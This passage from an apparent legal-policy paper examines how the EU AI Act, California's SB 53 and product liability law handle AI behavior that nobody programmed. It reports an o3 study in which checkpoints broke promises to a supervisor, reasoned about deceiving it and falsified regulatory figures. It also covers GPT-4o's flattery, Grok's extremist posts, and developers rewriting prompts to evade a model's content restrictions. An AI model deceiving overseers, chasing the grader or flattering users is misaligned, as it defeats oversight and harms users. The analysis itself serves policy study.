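A learned tendency can also stay hidden while a model does what its provider wants. In reinforcement learning, a grader, often an automated program, scores a model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The model may learn to do what users want or to do whatever the grader scores highly. As long as the grader rewards what users want, both tendencies produce the same behavior, so nobody can tell from that behavior which one the model learned.

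*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to separate the two possibilities. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety group Apollo Research, took checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, versions saved partway through its training, and fine-tuned two copies of each on thousands of invented memos, news articles and papers. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. None of the documents showed a model acting on either preference, so the copies had no behavior to imitate.

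Both copies then faced the same task. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, and it then had to choose between keeping the promise and completing the task. The researchers measured how much the model's choice depended on what it had learned about the grader:

gap = (promises broken when the grader rewards completion) − (promises broken when the grader rewards honesty)

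The gap was 16 percentage points (40% − 24%) for an early checkpoint and 78 points (87% − 9%) for a late one. The late checkpoint had already broken its promise close to 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the large change came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. In some transcripts, it wrote in its reasoning that it was about to deceive the supervisor. The gap widened in the same way in a second test, where the model could succeed only by falsifying figures in reports to regulators.

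The researchers checked whether later checkpoints had simply become better at absorbing documents. They repeated the procedure with harmless coding-style preferences, such as single or double quotation marks, and set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. Across 14 kinds of coding task, the pull toward the grader grew during training. The results changed comparatively little when the other three were set against one another, so the change was probably specific to the grader.

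The study covers a single training run, mostly with short tasks, and the growth was clear in some tasks and doubtful in others. The checkpoints had no safety training, so they were not the o3 that the public used. But the researchers found a similar effect in a different model, gpt-oss-120b, after another group had trained it in a way that rewarded cheating on software tests. In one test of coding style, the average shift toward the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 points after that training.

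Reward-seeking fits the Commission's description of an implicit objective better than it fits any other category in the Act. But the Act mentions implicit objectives only in its definition of an AI system, and no provision requires providers to identify them. The provider's tests might not reveal them either, because a test of whether the system achieves its intended purpose is a kind of grader, and a reward-seeking model would tend to pass it.

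### Flattery in GPT-4o and extremism in Grok

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI traced the behavior to several training changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that together these changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

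OpenAI had a written statement of how its models should behave, the Model Spec, which explicitly discourages this kind of flattery, but none of its pre-release checks tested for it. The tests it did run looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released the update anyway, a decision it later called wrong. It added an instruction to the system prompt on the Sunday after the release and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

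On July 8, 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler on the social network X. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that xAI blamed an update that had restored old written instructions for about 16 hours. The company named three of them: a description of Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", an instruction to reflect the tone and context of a post, and an instruction to reply like a human and keep things engaging.

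On xAI's account, people had written the cause of Grok's behavior. But the instructions did not mention Hitler, and two of them would look harmless to most readers. xAI had to remove lines and run experiments to find out which ones were responsible, much as OpenAI compared outputs to find the source of the goblins. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, adds that Grok's training probably contributed, along with a public change to its instructions over the July 4 weekend that told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims.

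A week later, xAI described another problem in a statement that Willison (2025) quotes. When users asked Grok 4 what it thought, it reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, and then searched for what xAI or Musk had said on the topic. Nobody at the company appears to have written an instruction to do this. xAI responded by changing the prompts, as OpenAI had first done with GPT-4o, so the fact that a company changes a prompt to address a problem doesn't show that written instructions caused it.

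A legal rule based on whether somebody had written the behavior would treat ChatGPT's flattery and Grok's extremism differently without a good reason. The concept of intended purpose treats them alike, because people used ChatGPT for conversation and Grok for replies on X, as both companies intended. Foreseeable misuse covers part of the Grok case, since Musk said that the chatbot had been "too compliant to user prompts", but Engadget notes that some of the Nazi references came without any prompting. Under the Act, both episodes would mainly be risks of intended use. Being a general chatbot did not in itself make either product high-risk, so the Article 9 duty to look for such risks would probably not have applied, even if it had been in force.

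### Texts that name learned tendencies

The EU's rules for general-purpose models come closer to addressing the problem. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), drafted by independent experts, sets out how providers can meet their duties under the Act. Its safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, usually those above the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, chairs of the drafting groups wrote that they had assumed the chapter would cover only about 5 to 15 providers. OpenAI signed the whole code, and xAI signed the safety chapter. According to the same site's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the code is voluntary, and providers may show compliance in other ways. The Commission has been able to enforce the underlying duties since August 2, 2026.

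Signatories to the code must identify a model's systemic risks and analyze their sources. The law firm BCLP reports that an appendix to the code divides these sources into a model's capabilities, such as an ability to carry out cyberattacks, and its propensities, meaning how it tends to behave. The propensities include misalignment with human intent, lawlessness, discriminatory bias and unreliable performance. Emergent misalignment and reward-seeking are both propensities, but the Act's own list of definitions has no term equivalent to "propensity".

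The code also requires signatories to reassess their safety framework when a model has developed, or is likely to develop, "materially changed capabilities and/or propensities" that materially change the systemic risk. A round of training that makes a model more deceptive can trigger this duty even if the provider has declared no new purpose and no user has misused the model. The code suggests reviewing training data, for example for signs of tampering, as one way to gather information about risks. A reviewer who knew about emergent misalignment could also look for insecure code.

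The code's attention to models' tendencies seems consistent with the Act, even though Article 3 defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models and doesn't mention tendencies. Recital 110 refers to unintended problems of control relating to alignment with human intent. A tendency to deceive also matters more in a model that is good at deceiving, so it is hard to assess the capability without the tendency. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the code names only four systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control over AI, cyberattacks and manipulation. Flattery on the scale of ChatGPT might contribute to manipulation, but a coding assistant that gives one bored person a dangerous suggestion would probably not create a systemic risk.

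The code does ask for a written description of behavior. *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (Chan, 2026) explains that signatories must tell the EU's AI Office which principles they intend a model to follow, how it should rank conflicting principles and instructions, which topics it should refuse, and what its system prompt contains. Chan argues that a company can't satisfy this by claiming to have no intentions. The code requires providers to state what they want and, separately, to evaluate the model, so it doesn't seem to assume that developers write the behavior. Chan thinks the statement gives providers a baseline for spotting deviations, and cites OpenAI's withdrawal of the GPT-4o update as an example. That update also shows that a baseline achieves little if nobody tests for the deviation.

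California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, describes harmful behavior by the model itself. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a frontier model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" and a model that, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. In each case, the risk must be foreseeable and material, and a single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

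SB 53 also requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, generally within 15 days of discovering them. These include loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt. The reporting duty doesn't depend on what the developer intended or on whether a user misused the model. The legislature evidently expected that a model might do things its developer didn't program or intend.

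The deception clause excludes deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it, and it covers other deception only if it demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. The broken promises in the study by Højmark and colleagues would not be reportable, since the researchers set up the test to provoke them. The same conduct could be reportable if it were directed against the real monitoring of a company's internal AI agents and the stakes were high enough. GPT-4o's flattery and Grok's posts fall far below the law's threshold for harm.

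### Whether a general purpose is broad enough

Some would say that general-purpose models don't need special rules about tendencies, because the purpose their providers declare already covers those tendencies. The Act defines a general-purpose AI system as one that can "serve a variety of purposes". A company that advertises an assistant for work, study and personal advice has declared all of those uses. If the assistant then flatters a distressed user or suggests a crime to a bored one, it has failed at something the company offered it for. The company chose to offer the model for many uses and profits from doing so, so it should answer for what the model does in all of them.

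This is a good argument about who should be responsible. Because responsibility depends on whether the use was intended, a provider can't easily avoid it by saying that nobody intended the behavior. The definition of intended purpose also helps, because it takes advertisements into account. Chan similarly argues that advertisements and a company's own evaluations can reveal intentions about behavior that the company left out of its official description.

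A weakness of the argument is that the provider decides how broad the purpose is. A provider can advertise an assistant for almost everything and still exclude the uses that carry the heaviest duties. CEE Legal Matters describes a hypothetical case in which Microsoft's terms of use forbid customers to screen job applications with its Copilot assistant, but a customer's employee does it anyway. The customer may then have changed the intended purpose and become, under the Act, the provider of a high-risk system. Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, calls these provisions a potential "massive time bomb" for companies that don't realize what they have taken on.

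A broad purpose also gives testers little guidance about which tendencies to look for. OpenAI's Model Spec has more than 30 principles, by Chan's count, and even 30 would form 435 pairs that might conflict. For AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps using other software, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) suggest a more concrete starting point in *AI Agents Under EU Law*. They advise providers to list every external action the agent can take, along with its data flows, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. A coding agent's list might include running tests, changing files and releasing software. Such a list is more useful than a general statement of purpose, but it doesn't show what the agent tends to do. They also conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behavior drifts in use and nobody can trace the change.

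A broad purpose does not trigger the duties about propensities, because those depend on the amount of training. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, one of the two models in which the effect of insecure code was most pronounced, has about 32 billion weights, and its developers trained it on roughly 23.5 trillion tokens. The usual estimate of its training compute is therefore 6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (2.35 × 10^13) = 4.5 × 10^24 operations. That easily meets the Commission's test for a general-purpose model but is less than half the amount needed for the presumption of systemic risk. Unless the Commission designates the model individually, its provider must supply documentation and have a copyright policy, but has no duty under the code to assess what the model tends to do.

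## Who answers for a model that others adapt or retrain

Many companies that sell AI systems did not train the models inside them. A hiring tool may contain a model that one company trained and another adjusted, inside software that a third company wrote. The AI Act assigns each company a role based mainly on what it supplies, under whose name and for what purpose, and much less on who produced a particular behavior. Regulators can therefore hold a company responsible for behavior that nobody programmed, but that company may be unable to find or fix the cause.

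### How a user becomes a provider

The provider of a high-risk system has most of the duties. It must manage risks, control the quality of training data, write technical documentation, and design the system so that people can oversee it. A deployer is a person or organization that uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than private activity. Deployers of high-risk systems must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs.

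Under Article 25, a deployer, a distributor or anyone else can become a provider. According to the newsletter datalawgy, in *Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, this can happen when a company puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. A company can do the first and last without training anything.

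The original provider then stops being the provider of that specific system, but it must help the new provider. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, specifies that this help includes technical documentation, information about "known limitations and failure modes", and targeted access for testing and validation. A developer can supply all of this for a trained model. People discover failure modes by watching a system, so the new list doesn't require anyone to have specified the system's behavior.

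According to the law firm Cooley, the amending regulation entered into force on July 27, 2026. It postponed high-risk provisions, including Article 25, to December 2, 2027.

### One hiring tool, four companies

Suppose company A trains a general-purpose language model. Company B fine-tunes it on several thousand assessments that recruiters wrote about past applicants. Company C adds a system prompt, connects the model to a database of applications and a calendar, and sells the result as a tool for ranking job applicants. Company D, a retailer, uses it to fill jobs in its shops.

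Nannini and colleagues classify agents that do this kind of work as high-risk. They point out that such an agent and the model inside it are legally separate and have separate rules.

| Company | What it does | Usual role | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Trains the model | Provider of a general-purpose model | Documentation, copyright policy, public summary of training content; risk assessment if the model has systemic risk |
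| B | Fine-tunes it | Supplier of a model | Written agreement with C |
| C | Adds prompt and tools, sells it for hiring | Provider of a high-risk system | Risk management, data quality, documentation, oversight, conformity assessment |
| D | Screens applicants with it | Deployer | Follow instructions, oversee, monitor, inform applicants |

B has the lightest duties, although its fine-tuning may have shaped how the tool treats applicants more than anything else did. Article 25(4) requires C to have a written agreement with its suppliers about the information and technical access it needs. The article already covered suppliers of systems, tools, services, components and processes, and the 2026 amendment added "AI model" to that list. A lawyer could already have argued that a model is a component, so the amendment probably clarifies the existing duty more than it extends it.

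C needs those agreements because it has to show that the training data, which A and B chose, meet the Act's quality criteria. If A publishes its weights for anyone to download, Article 25(4) still applies, because its exemption for open-source suppliers does not cover general-purpose models. A seems unlikely to sign an agreement with every company that uses those weights to build a hiring tool.

Roles change if C sells a general office assistant instead. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels regulation think tank CERRE, covers several versions of this case. If D builds a recruiting tool on top of the assistant, with a prompt that takes in a batch of CVs and returns a ranked shortlist, D becomes the provider of a high-risk system. If D's recruiters rank applicants themselves and only ask the assistant to summarize CVs or compare candidates' degrees, it is unclear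 whether D has changed the assistant's purpose enough to become a provider. A low threshold would turn many ordinary employers into providers. The Act exempts systems that only perform preparatory tasks, but never those that profile people, and systematically comparing candidates may well be profiling.

C can avoid the duty to help D by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its assistant into a high-risk system. CERRE notes that nobody has settled where C must state this or whether C also needs technical safeguards to back it up. Article 25(4), which covers written agreements, has no such opt-out, so C might avoid the first duty and still have to cooperate under that provision. C may not know that D has modified the assistant, since D appears to have no direct duty to tell C.

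AI agents raise a more basic problem. An agent with access to D's email and personnel files might start sorting applicants while carrying out a broader instruction, such as preparing the shops for the holiday season, even though nobody deployed it for hiring. CERRE argues that Article 25 is poorly suited to systems whose purpose emerges from their own behavior, because the article depends on someone having modified the intended purpose. This part of Article 25 comes close to assuming programmed behavior, since it treats a system's move into a sensitive field as a person's decision.

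### When no single step caused the behavior

Suppose D notices that C's hiring tool is less likely to shortlist applicants who have taken a career break. C copies a set of CVs, adds a two-year gap to each copy, and runs both sets through four combinations of model and prompt. The invented figures below show how much the gap lowers an applicant's chance of being shortlisted, in percentage points.

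| | Neutral prompt | C's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| A's original model | 1 | 2 |
| B's fine-tuned model | 2 | 12 |

B's fine-tuning alone adds 1 point, and so does C's prompt alone. Together they add 11 points, 9 of which appear only when both are present, perhaps because B's recruiters valued steady employment and C's prompt asks for "reliable" staff. B can truthfully report that its model is nearly harmless under a neutral prompt, and C can say the same of its prompt without B's fine-tuning. The experiment identified the cause, but the cause is a combination that neither company chose. D could not have run the experiment, because it can only use the finished tool.

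The Act doesn't require anyone to establish where the bias came from. As the provider of the hiring tool, C must deal with it regardless, much as a carmaker must deal with a faulty brake bought from a supplier. This is a sensible rule for learned behavior. Its weakness is that C probably cannot repair B's weights, though it can rewrite the prompt, filter the output or go back to A's model.

Supervision is divided too. Under the amended Article 75, the EU's AI Office alone supervises systems built on a general-purpose model if the same company or group developed both, with exceptions for fields such as law enforcement and banking. If A had made the whole hiring tool, one authority would supervise it. When the four companies are unrelated, the Commission supervises A's model while national authorities supervise C and D, and anyone investigating the career-break problem would need evidence from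 both sides.

Within a single large developer, responsibility is clearer. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that signatories must assign people to oversee, own, monitor and independently check systemic risks. The four companies can divide such tasks only by contract.

### AlienChat and the edge of the model

The division of duties depends on where the model ends and the system begins. Sun and colleagues, who count only the weights and architecture as the model, apply this boundary to a criminal case in China, which the *Yangtse Evening Post* reports in *“国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判* (2026) ("Appeal ruling in China's first obscenity case against an AI service provider"). In May 2023, two developers and others began building AlienChat, an AI companion app. They connected it to a language model from abroad and rewrote the system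 prompt to get around the model's restrictions on sexual content. More than 116,000 people registered, and over 24,000 of them paid a total of more than 3.63 million yuan. Examiners sampled 12,495 chats from 150 paying users and judged 3,618 of them, or 29%, obscene.

In September 2025 a Shanghai court sentenced the two developers to four years and 18 months in prison, respectively, for producing obscene material for profit. Yicai Global's *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial* reports that the appeal court adjourned in January 2026 to obtain expert opinions on technical issues. On December 3, 2026, the court changed the offense to producing and disseminating obscene material and left the sentences unchanged.

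Sun and colleagues read the original ruling as placing the fault with the system's developer, because the parts around the model had drawn out the behavior. The prompt is on the system side of their boundary, so the case fits. But the boundary doesn't show where the behavior came from, since a model that had never learned to write sexual text could not have obeyed the prompt. The conviction is easier to explain by the developers' intent to remove a restriction and charge for the result.

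A court in Yuyao, in eastern China, gave fuller reasons in a similar case, reported by 法治日报 (*Legal Daily*) in *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026) ("Developers jailed for 'training' AI model to output obscene images for profit"). Six people had rewritten system prompts, set up characters for users to choose from, and added a tool that produced more than 370,000 images. They argued that users had picked the characters and typed the requests. The court replied that the defendants had built the technical framework within which users acted, and had substantial control over the output. Their prison sentences ranged from three years and one month to three years and ten months, and none appealed.

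The judge said the defendants had "trained" the model into a criminal tool. The methods in the report are mostly prompts and software, which don't change a model's weights, so engineers would not call this training. The imprecise wording did no harm because the court's test was control. That test would be harder to apply to a developer who wrote an innocent prompt but whose app began producing obscene content anyway. This developer built the framework but did not intend the output and may not have been able to predict it.

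The EU's new ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material, partly addresses that situation. It has applied since December 2, 2026. A provider breaks it by offering a system for this purpose, or by offering one without adequate safeguards whose "design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functionalities" make such output reasonably foreseeable and reproducible. The rule lists training as a possible cause and does not require intent. It does not hold the provider responsible when someone else had to make a significant technical modification first. The preamble's suggested safeguards include cleaning data and training a model to refuse, which are usually A's work, and filtering outputs, which C can do. But because the ban applies to systems, C may have to answer for gaps in A's training.

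A remedy can also miss the part that caused the problem. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT, citing the use of personal data in training. It let the service resume after OpenAI added disclosures. Sun and colleagues point out that the disclosures changed the system, but the personal data may have remained in the model.

### The one-third rule for fine-tuning

B's light duties depend on a rule of thumb. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, a company that modifies such a model becomes a provider of it if the change in generality, capabilities or systemic risk is significant. The Commission's indicative sign of this is computing power:

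compute used for the modification > 1/3 × compute used to train the original model

If the modifier cannot determine or estimate how much compute was used to train the original model, the threshold is a third of 10^23 operations, or a third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk. A modifier that exceeds the threshold has to document only its modification, including the new training data.

Almost no ordinary fine-tuning comes near the line. Take Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, which became broadly hostile after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code. If we generously allow 1,000 tokens (fragments of text) for each example, the fine-tuning used 6 million tokens, against 23.5 trillion in the original training. The number of weights is the same in both calculations, so it cancels out:

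6 million / 23.5 trillion ≈ 1 / 3,900,000

To become a provider under the rule of thumb, the company would have had to train on 7.8 trillion tokens, about 1.3 million times as many as it did. The fine-tuning took roughly 6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (6 × 10^6) = 1.2 × 10^18 operations, and the fallback threshold, a third of 10^23, is nearly 30,000 times that.

Compute is therefore a very poor measure of how much a modification changes behavior. The rule is easier to defend as a way to limit paperwork. If every small fine-tune made its author a model provider, thousands of firms would have to produce documentation that mostly repeated the original developer's. In high-risk uses, someone further down the chain has to assess the finished system anyway. That leaves a gap in other uses, such as companion apps and coding assistants, where the high-risk rules usually don't require B or its customers to check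 what the fine-tuning did.

The guidelines leave some room to close this gap, because they treat compute only as an indication of whether a change is significant, which is the underlying test. A fine-tune that uses little compute but removes a powerful model's refusals arguably changes the model's systemic risk. But a rule of thumb is useful mainly because companies can rely on it, so B would have good reason to object if the AI Office set it aside afterwards.

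The Act's preamble gives further relief to companies that modify a model purely for internal use. According to CERRE, this relief applies only if the use is not essential to a service for others and does not affect people's rights, and the model does not have systemic risk. A retailer that modified a model to screen its own job applicants would probably fail the condition about rights.

### Retraining as a substantial modification

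A model's behavior can keep changing long after the model passes to another company. For high-risk systems, the Act covers such changes under the term "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change made after a system enters the market that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or modifies the system's intended purpose. Whoever makes such a change must have the system assessed again, as if it were new. The 2026 amendments did not change this definition.

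Here the test is the effect of the change, regardless of how much compute it used. If B sold an assessed hiring system and D fine-tuned it on 6,000 examples that made it discriminate, D would become the system's provider, even though the training run would be far too small to make D the provider of a general-purpose model.

CERRE describes several changes to a hiring tool that might or might not qualify:

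- The employer retrains it on the latest twelve months of applications, and its accuracy shifts slightly between demographic groups.
- The employer lowers the cut-off for the shortlist through a settings page that the vendor supplied.
- The employer extends a tool for shop jobs to every job in the company.
- The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version.

The settings page shows that behavior can change a lot without new code or training. Of the four changes, replacing the model is the most likely to count as substantial, since the old test results are weak evidence about the new weights. Whether any of the four counts depends on what the provider wrote in the first assessment, so a provider can reduce later work by describing the system broadly at the start.

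The EU's general guide to product rules, on which the concept draws, lets a manufacturer skip tests of anything that a modification did not affect. This suits written software fairly well, because a programmer who changes how a tax calculator rounds its results can show that the tax rates are unchanged. But retraining may change every weight in a model, so a developer who wants to reuse last year's bias test results has to repeat many of the tests to show that the results still hold, which saves little work.

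The word "design" in the transitional rules fits trained models even less well. A high-risk system already on the market before the new duties apply is exempt from most of them unless its design changes significantly. The Omnibus's preamble says that further units of the same type and model are exempt too, "as long as the design of that high-risk AI system remains unchanged". If a vendor launches a hiring tool in November 2027 and retrains it every month, its architecture and code may stay the same for years while its rankings change completely. The Act's main duties would then apply only if weights count as part of the "design". They should count, since they determine what the tool does, but someone who thinks of design as what engineers draw up could reasonably disagree.

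### Changes agreed in advance

Article 43(4) gives developers a way to retrain without a new assessment each time. If a high-risk system continues to learn after entering the market, changes that the provider determined in advance and recorded in the technical documentation are not substantial modifications. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as one the provider did not foresee or plan, which has much the same effect for scheduled retraining.

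For example, the bank's first assessment of its lending program might record that it will recalculate the income threshold every quarter from the latest records. It might also record that the bank will use the new threshold only if it lies between 2.0 and 3.0 and the program refuses no more than one in twenty good borrowers in a fixed test. A move from 2.5 to 2.75 that passes the test can go ahead, but a move to 3.5 is outside the plan. The bank can set these limits without knowing what the next threshold will be.

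The United States has a similar arrangement for medical devices. Congress authorized predetermined change control plans in December 2022. A manufacturer submits a plan with its device, and if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application. In guidance from December 2024, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe each planned modification, provide a protocol for developing, testing and releasing it, and assess its benefits and risks. The modifications should be specific enough to test, and the device must keep its intended use.

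For example, a company that sells software for reading chest X-rays could plan to retrain it on images from new scanners, and promise to release an update only if it finds at least 90% of the tumors in a fixed set of test images. The plan specifies results and procedures, which a trained model can satisfy, but not the model's weights. The main difference from the EU is that the FDA reviews the plan before the device goes on sale, whereas the provider of a hiring tool in the EU generally assesses its own system, including its plan for changing it.

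A plan for updating a model can fail if it allows small changes to add up. For example, if a hiring tool's plan lets each monthly update lower the shortlisting rate for women by up to 1 percentage point from the previous version, the rate could fall by 12 points in a year without breaking the plan. Measuring every update against the version in the original assessment would limit the total fall to 1 point. CERRE suggests that regulators could periodically check whether small updates add up to a substantial modification, but otherwise recommends keeping routine updates outside the regime. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the members that gave support or input to its series of papers, and companies like these would benefit from that approach. Even so, CERRE's argument that heavy duties would discourage useful updates is reasonable.

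They can also fail because other systems depend on the one that changes. In a hospital example from CERRE, software that scores patients' risk before surgery gets a planned update and becomes more accurate for elderly people. Another company's alarm system on the ward uses those scores to decide how closely to watch each patient. The alarm system has not changed, but the scores now mean something slightly different, so it may perform worse even though the update complied with its plan.

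### Shifts that nobody planned

These rules work best when a developer knows that a change is coming and what to measure. Scheduled retraining meets both conditions, but a system's behavior can also change when the developer does not expect it or does not know what to measure. Suppose D's applicants start using chatbots to write their CVs, and C's hiring tool, which learned from older CVs, begins to favor the people with the best chatbots. The tool's weights, prompt and purpose have not changed, so there has probably been no substantial modification to the AI system, although its rankings have become much less useful.

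In other cases the developer plans an update but not its effect, as with the GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. If a high-risk system had a similar update under a change plan, the update could pass every check in the plan. The flattery would still not be a predetermined change, so the exemption in Article 43(4) would not cover it, and a lawyer could call it a substantial modification if it affected compliance. But the provider would find this out only after the release, too late for an assessment that is meant to happen before a product is used.

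At that point, it helps to notice the problem quickly and be able to undo it. The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale, and under Article 20 a provider with reason to think that its system no longer complies must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. OpenAI restored the old version of GPT-4o, but C could do the same with its hiring tool only if it had kept the earlier version and A and B still allowed it to run the old model.

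## When learned behavior makes a product defective

Most duties of providers and deployers apply before anyone gets hurt, while product liability law applies afterwards. It requires the manufacturer of a defective product to compensate people injured by it, often without proof that the manufacturer was careless. If a programmer types the wrong rate into a tax calculator, the program is plainly defective because it departs from what the programmer meant. But a trained model can cause harm when its weights are exactly as training left them and nobody decided how it should behave in that situation.

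### A person pushing a bicycle

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier movement, which it needed to predict her path. Uber's engineers had also programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking, to avoid braking for false alarms.

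The classifications presumably came from a trained component, but people had written the delay and the rule that discarded Herzberg's track. Uber had not sold the car, and it settled with her family, so no court decided whether the car was a defective product.

Suppose a carmaker sells a self-driving car whose model learned to recognize road users from labeled images, very few of which showed people pushing bicycles at night. One night the car fails to recognize a woman pushing a bicycle, hits her and breaks her leg. The code ran as its programmers intended, and every car of this type has the same weights.

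### Manufacturing, design and warning defects

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law, but many states recognize the three kinds of defect in the 1998 *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, published by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, even if the manufacturer took all possible care. It has a design defect if it is not reasonably safe because it lacks a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced its foreseeable risks. It has a warning defect if it is not reasonably safe because it lacks reasonable instructions or warnings that would have reduced those risks.

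The first category, manufacturing defects, comes closest to assuming that somebody wrote the behavior, because it compares the product with a plan. If the plan for the driving model is its weights, only a car with a corrupted copy would have a manufacturing defect. If the plan is a specification of results, such as recognizing 99% of pedestrians at night from 50 meters, a model that recognizes 94% falls short in every car, and courts usually treat a flaw that every unit shares as a design issue.

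The woman has a better argument for a manufacturing defect if there was a mistake in training. Suppose the carmaker wanted people pushing bicycles labeled as pedestrians, but a contractor labeled 5,000 of them as bicycles. The model then departs from the training the carmaker planned, much as a bridge made from a bad batch of steel departs from its drawings. If a court accepted this argument, the carmaker couldn't defend itself by showing that it was careful. With a design claim, she would usually have to show that the carmaker could reasonably have done something better.

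A warning in the car's manual would do little for a woman pushing a bicycle after dark, because she never sees the manual. Warning that the car can fail to detect people in her situation could help an owner who reads it and keeps watching the road. But the carmaker can warn only about failures it has found or should have found. Under the *Restatement*, a warning also generally doesn't excuse a manufacturer that could reasonably have adopted a safer design.

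### Safer alternatives to a trained model

The remaining possibility is a design defect. No one designed the car to overlook her, but people chose its training data, its architecture and the software around the model. They could have collected other images, trained the model for longer, added a written rule, limited the car to daytime driving, or not released it. The invented figures below compare the car as sold with two of these alternatives.

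| Version | Missed per 1,000 people pushing bicycles | Missed per 1,000 other pedestrians | Needless emergency stops per 10,000 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| As sold | 60 | 5 | 2 |
| Retrained on 20,000 more images of people pushing bicycles | 10 | 7 | 2 |
| As sold, plus a written rule to brake for any unidentified object ahead | 15 | 3 | 9 |

The retrained model looks like the obvious alternative, since it misses far fewer people like her. But in this example retraining also makes the model slightly worse at recognizing everyone else. If cars meet 50 other pedestrians for each person pushing a bicycle, the number of people missed in 51,000 encounters at night is

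as sold: 60 + (50 × 5) = 310

retrained: 10 + (50 × 7) = 360

with the written rule: 15 + (50 × 3) = 165

The retrained model would probably have saved the woman's leg but injured more people overall. Under the *Restatement*, an alternative that would have prevented the claimant's injury is not good enough if it introduces equal or greater dangers elsewhere. The written rule is the better candidate, although a jury would have to weigh the extra emergency stops, some of which might cause rear-end collisions.

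American courts seldom find that a product should not have been released at all, though the *Restatement* allows for a design so dangerous and of so little use that nobody should sell it. When a company updates software, however, not releasing the update may just mean keeping the old version. Someone harmed by the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 could point to the previous version, which OpenAI restored within days, as the alternative. Federal evidence rules stop claimants from using a later repair to prove a defect, but the previous version was in use before the harm.

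To win, the woman must also show that the alternative would have prevented her injury. Her expert can replay the car's sensor recording through the changed system and see whether it brakes. With the written rule, one replay may be enough. The result of retraining is less certain, because training usually starts from random weights and two runs on the same data can produce models that differ in rare cases. The expert could train 20 models on the improved data. If 17 recognize her, the alternative would more likely than not have worked.

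Twenty training runs may cost far more than compensation for a broken leg, and they require the carmaker's data. The *Restatement* lets claimants use expert testimony instead of building a prototype. This is reasonable for a machine guard, because an engineer can predict its effect from a drawing, but an expert who hasn't trained the alternative model can predict much less about its behavior. American claimants can demand documents and data from the other side before trial, which helps, but proof is difficult mainly for people who can't afford the training runs.

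In some states, a claimant can instead use the consumer expectations test, under which a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. This test does not require the claimant to show an alternative design. Florida's Supreme Court kept it in 2015 and declined to add that requirement. In California, a claimant may use the same test or show that the design caused the injury, in which case the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. California limits the consumer expectations test to products whose safety people can judge from everyday experience. Jurors know that an attentive driver would usually brake for a woman with a bicycle, so the test could apply here even if none of them understands neural networks.

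### Expected safety in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) uses one test for all three kinds of problem. Under Article 7, a product is defective if it is less safe than "a person is entitled to expect" or than the law requires. The woman doesn't have to classify the flaw or propose a better model.

The directive covers products first marketed after December 8, 2026. A correction in May 2026 made this date a day earlier, because otherwise neither the new directive nor the 1985 one it replaces would have covered products first marketed on December 9. Cars already on sale remain under the old directive, whose text did not mention software.

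Most provisions in the new directive work whether or not anybody wrote the behavior that caused the harm.

| Provision | Does it work without an author of the behavior? |
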